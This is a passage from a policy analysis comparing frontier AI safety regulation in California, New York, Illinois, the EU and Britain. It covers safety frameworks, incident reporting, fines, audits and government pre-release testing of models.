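| Who gets the framework | The public | The public, and a new state office if it asks for copies | The public | The Commission's AI Office |
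| Who must accept it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Outside check | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice, with exceptions |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
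| What the fine is for | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or breaking the company's own framework | The same | The same, or a missing audit | Breaking the Act, withholding documents or access, or ignoring an order |

California's Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Developers send these every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" of their choice. In New York, the state office has to agree to any other schedule.

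The incident reports could eventually help regulators compare developers, but the public will see little of them. All three states plan yearly reports that combine the incidents without naming the companies, so outsiders will see how many incidents the industry had but not which company had the most.

Even regulators will receive limited data. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft before anyone is hurt. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes late amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to those causing actual harm. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep. One company could therefore submit a full record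 of what its model did, while another describes the same kind of failure in a single paragraph.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other means.

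The Code's Safety and Security chapter fixes more than the American laws do. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Meta's framework left out the last two. Signatories must also divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. By the time a model goes on sale, they must normally give the AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable.

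Developers still choose the tests, the boundaries between tiers and the level of risk they will accept. One company could set a boundary at 40% on its own biology test and another at 70% on a different one. Both boundaries would be measurable, but the AI Office could not tell which was stricter without running both tests on the same model.

The European Commission can now request documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's sale, wherever the developer is based, and can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

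The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, but it doesn't require the Commission to test every model. The Commission may also lack the staff to do this often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose AI by 2030.

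### The cost of a precise promise

In all three states, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. This makes its published commitments enforceable, but it also makes vague commitments safer for the company than precise ones.

Suppose Developer A promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for four weeks before release, while Developer B promises only "appropriate expert testing". Both then release a model after two weeks of testing. A has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million in California, but B has probably done nothing wrong. A would therefore have good reason to use B's vaguer wording in the next version of its framework.

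A could also change its framework before releasing the model. No one has to approve the change, and A would have 30 days to publish it, so the public might not learn that A had dropped the promise until after the release.

The fine is unlikely to worry these companies much. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be required to publish a framework. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, while the EU's maximum would be about 3%, or $300 million. But the bad publicity from a state lawsuit over a broken safety promise may matter more.

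It is hard to tell how much the laws have affected what developers promise. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years. SB 53 was not in force for much of that time, so the risk of fines can't fully explain this. Developers also face some pressure to make firm commitments, because graders such as SaferAI give those higher scores.

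New York's wording may help a little. California requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A court could decide that "appropriate expert testing" is not detailed enough under New York's law.

A legal minimum would be a more reliable remedy. If the law required every developer to undergo at least four weeks of outside testing, B could not gain an advantage through vague wording, and a developer that promised six weeks could be fined only for falling below four. The EU instead attaches fines to duties in the Act, so a developer that failed to mitigate a serious risk could be fined however carefully it had worded its framework.

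### Trust but verify

The American approach comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI bill. It recommends a policy of "trust but verify", in which the state draws on companies' expertise because they have most of it, but outsiders verify their claims. The report bases this partly on the history of regulating consumer products and energy.

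*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 tries to address this by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

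Singer and several co-authors also worked on the 2025 report, so the two are not independent support for the approach. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

So far, California has relied more on trusting developers than on checking their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, but SB 53 does not give it the power to test a model or demand the results behind a summary. Developers can also redact trade secrets from what they publish. Singer and colleagues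 accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish. California left this out of SB 53, which instead asks each developer to explain how it incorporates existing standards and industry best practices. If the industry agreed on a good standard for testing, this requirement could spread it without a new law. Until then, the requirement does little to make frameworks comparable.

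Singer and colleagues say that one of the first choices California has to make is how detailed frameworks should be, and they expect these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. A more detailed framework gives an auditor more to check, but it also goes out of date sooner and contains more commitments that the developer can currently be fined for breaking. A state could limit these drawbacks by requiring detail only where outsiders need it to compare claims, such as which test a developer used, what score triggers safeguards and how the developer counts refusals.

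### What the Illinois audit can find

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions.

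In the version of the bill printed before final passage, auditors see the unredacted documents. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee cannot depend on what they find. The developer still chooses and pays them, as railway companies do with their assessors, so a developer could look for a lenient one.

The larger limitation is that the audit covers only compliance with the developer's framework, not the framework's quality. Suppose Developer C requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 40% on a test of dangerous biology, and Developer D requires them at 80%. Each has a model that scores 60%. C adds the safeguards and D does not, but both pass their audits because both followed their frameworks. If C forgot one safeguard, only C would fail, even though its model would still be better protected than D's.

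Federal proposals would keep this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the three state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making companies publish and implement frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's practices to be adequate for the risks. That is fair for the American laws, though the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks comes closer to requiring adequacy.

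### Government tests before release

A government could avoid much of the difficulty of comparing companies' own tests by testing every model itself. It could give each model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, and count refusals the same way. It could also keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train their models on them. Even an honest company's document about its own model cannot provide these common test conditions.

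American developers have no general legal duty to submit models for such tests. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and works with some developers voluntarily, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

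The arrangement has been less voluntary than it sounds. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether every developer was being held to the same standard.

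OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the same plan would write the state laws into federal law and then override the states. Evaluations by one federal body would help regulators compare models, but a developer could ignore a bad result unless that body could block a release. Rushed testing could also make a model look safer than it is, because testers may need weeks to find out what it can do with better tools.

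A common test would not necessarily produce a clear ranking. Suppose Model X completes 90 of 200 dangerous tasks (45%) and Model Y completes 70 (35%). With so few tasks, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. More tasks would narrow the range.

A test of ability would also miss part of the risk. Suppose the testers used versions of X and Y that do not refuse requests, and the safeguards on the released versions block 99% of dangerous requests to X and 90% of those to Y. X would complete about 0.45% of dangerous requests and Y about 3.5%, so Y would be nearly eight times as likely to help an attacker, despite its lower score on the test. The government could test the safeguards too, but it would still know little about how well a developer protects its weights from theft, or what the model does inside the company before release.

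A single test can also have a blind spot that affects everyone who uses it, as the Netherlands found when it prescribed one program for estimating risk at chemical plants. If the government has no test for a hazard, no model will fail because of it. Developers' own safety documents remain useful because one of them may describe a hazard that the government had not thought to test for.

### British proposals

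Britain has a well-regarded government tester, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The institute depends on developers' cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if it and the developer disagree about whether the model is safe.

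Britain has no definition of acceptable harm, no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to stop a release. If Parliament filled these five gaps, the resulting rules would look much like the offshore system.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The American laws define a catastrophe but let each developer decide how much risk of one to accept. A government threshold would let reviewers hold every developer to the same standard, even if each used a different method to show that its model met it.

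The report also suggests that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the general duty in British workplace safety law. Developers would then gain less from making vague promises, because a court would look at what they did to prevent harm as well as what they had promised.

Enforcing such a duty would be difficult, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should come after international principles. On 30 November, he said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. If the principles do not define the harms or the tests, a developer could satisfy several governments with safety documents that none of them can compare.
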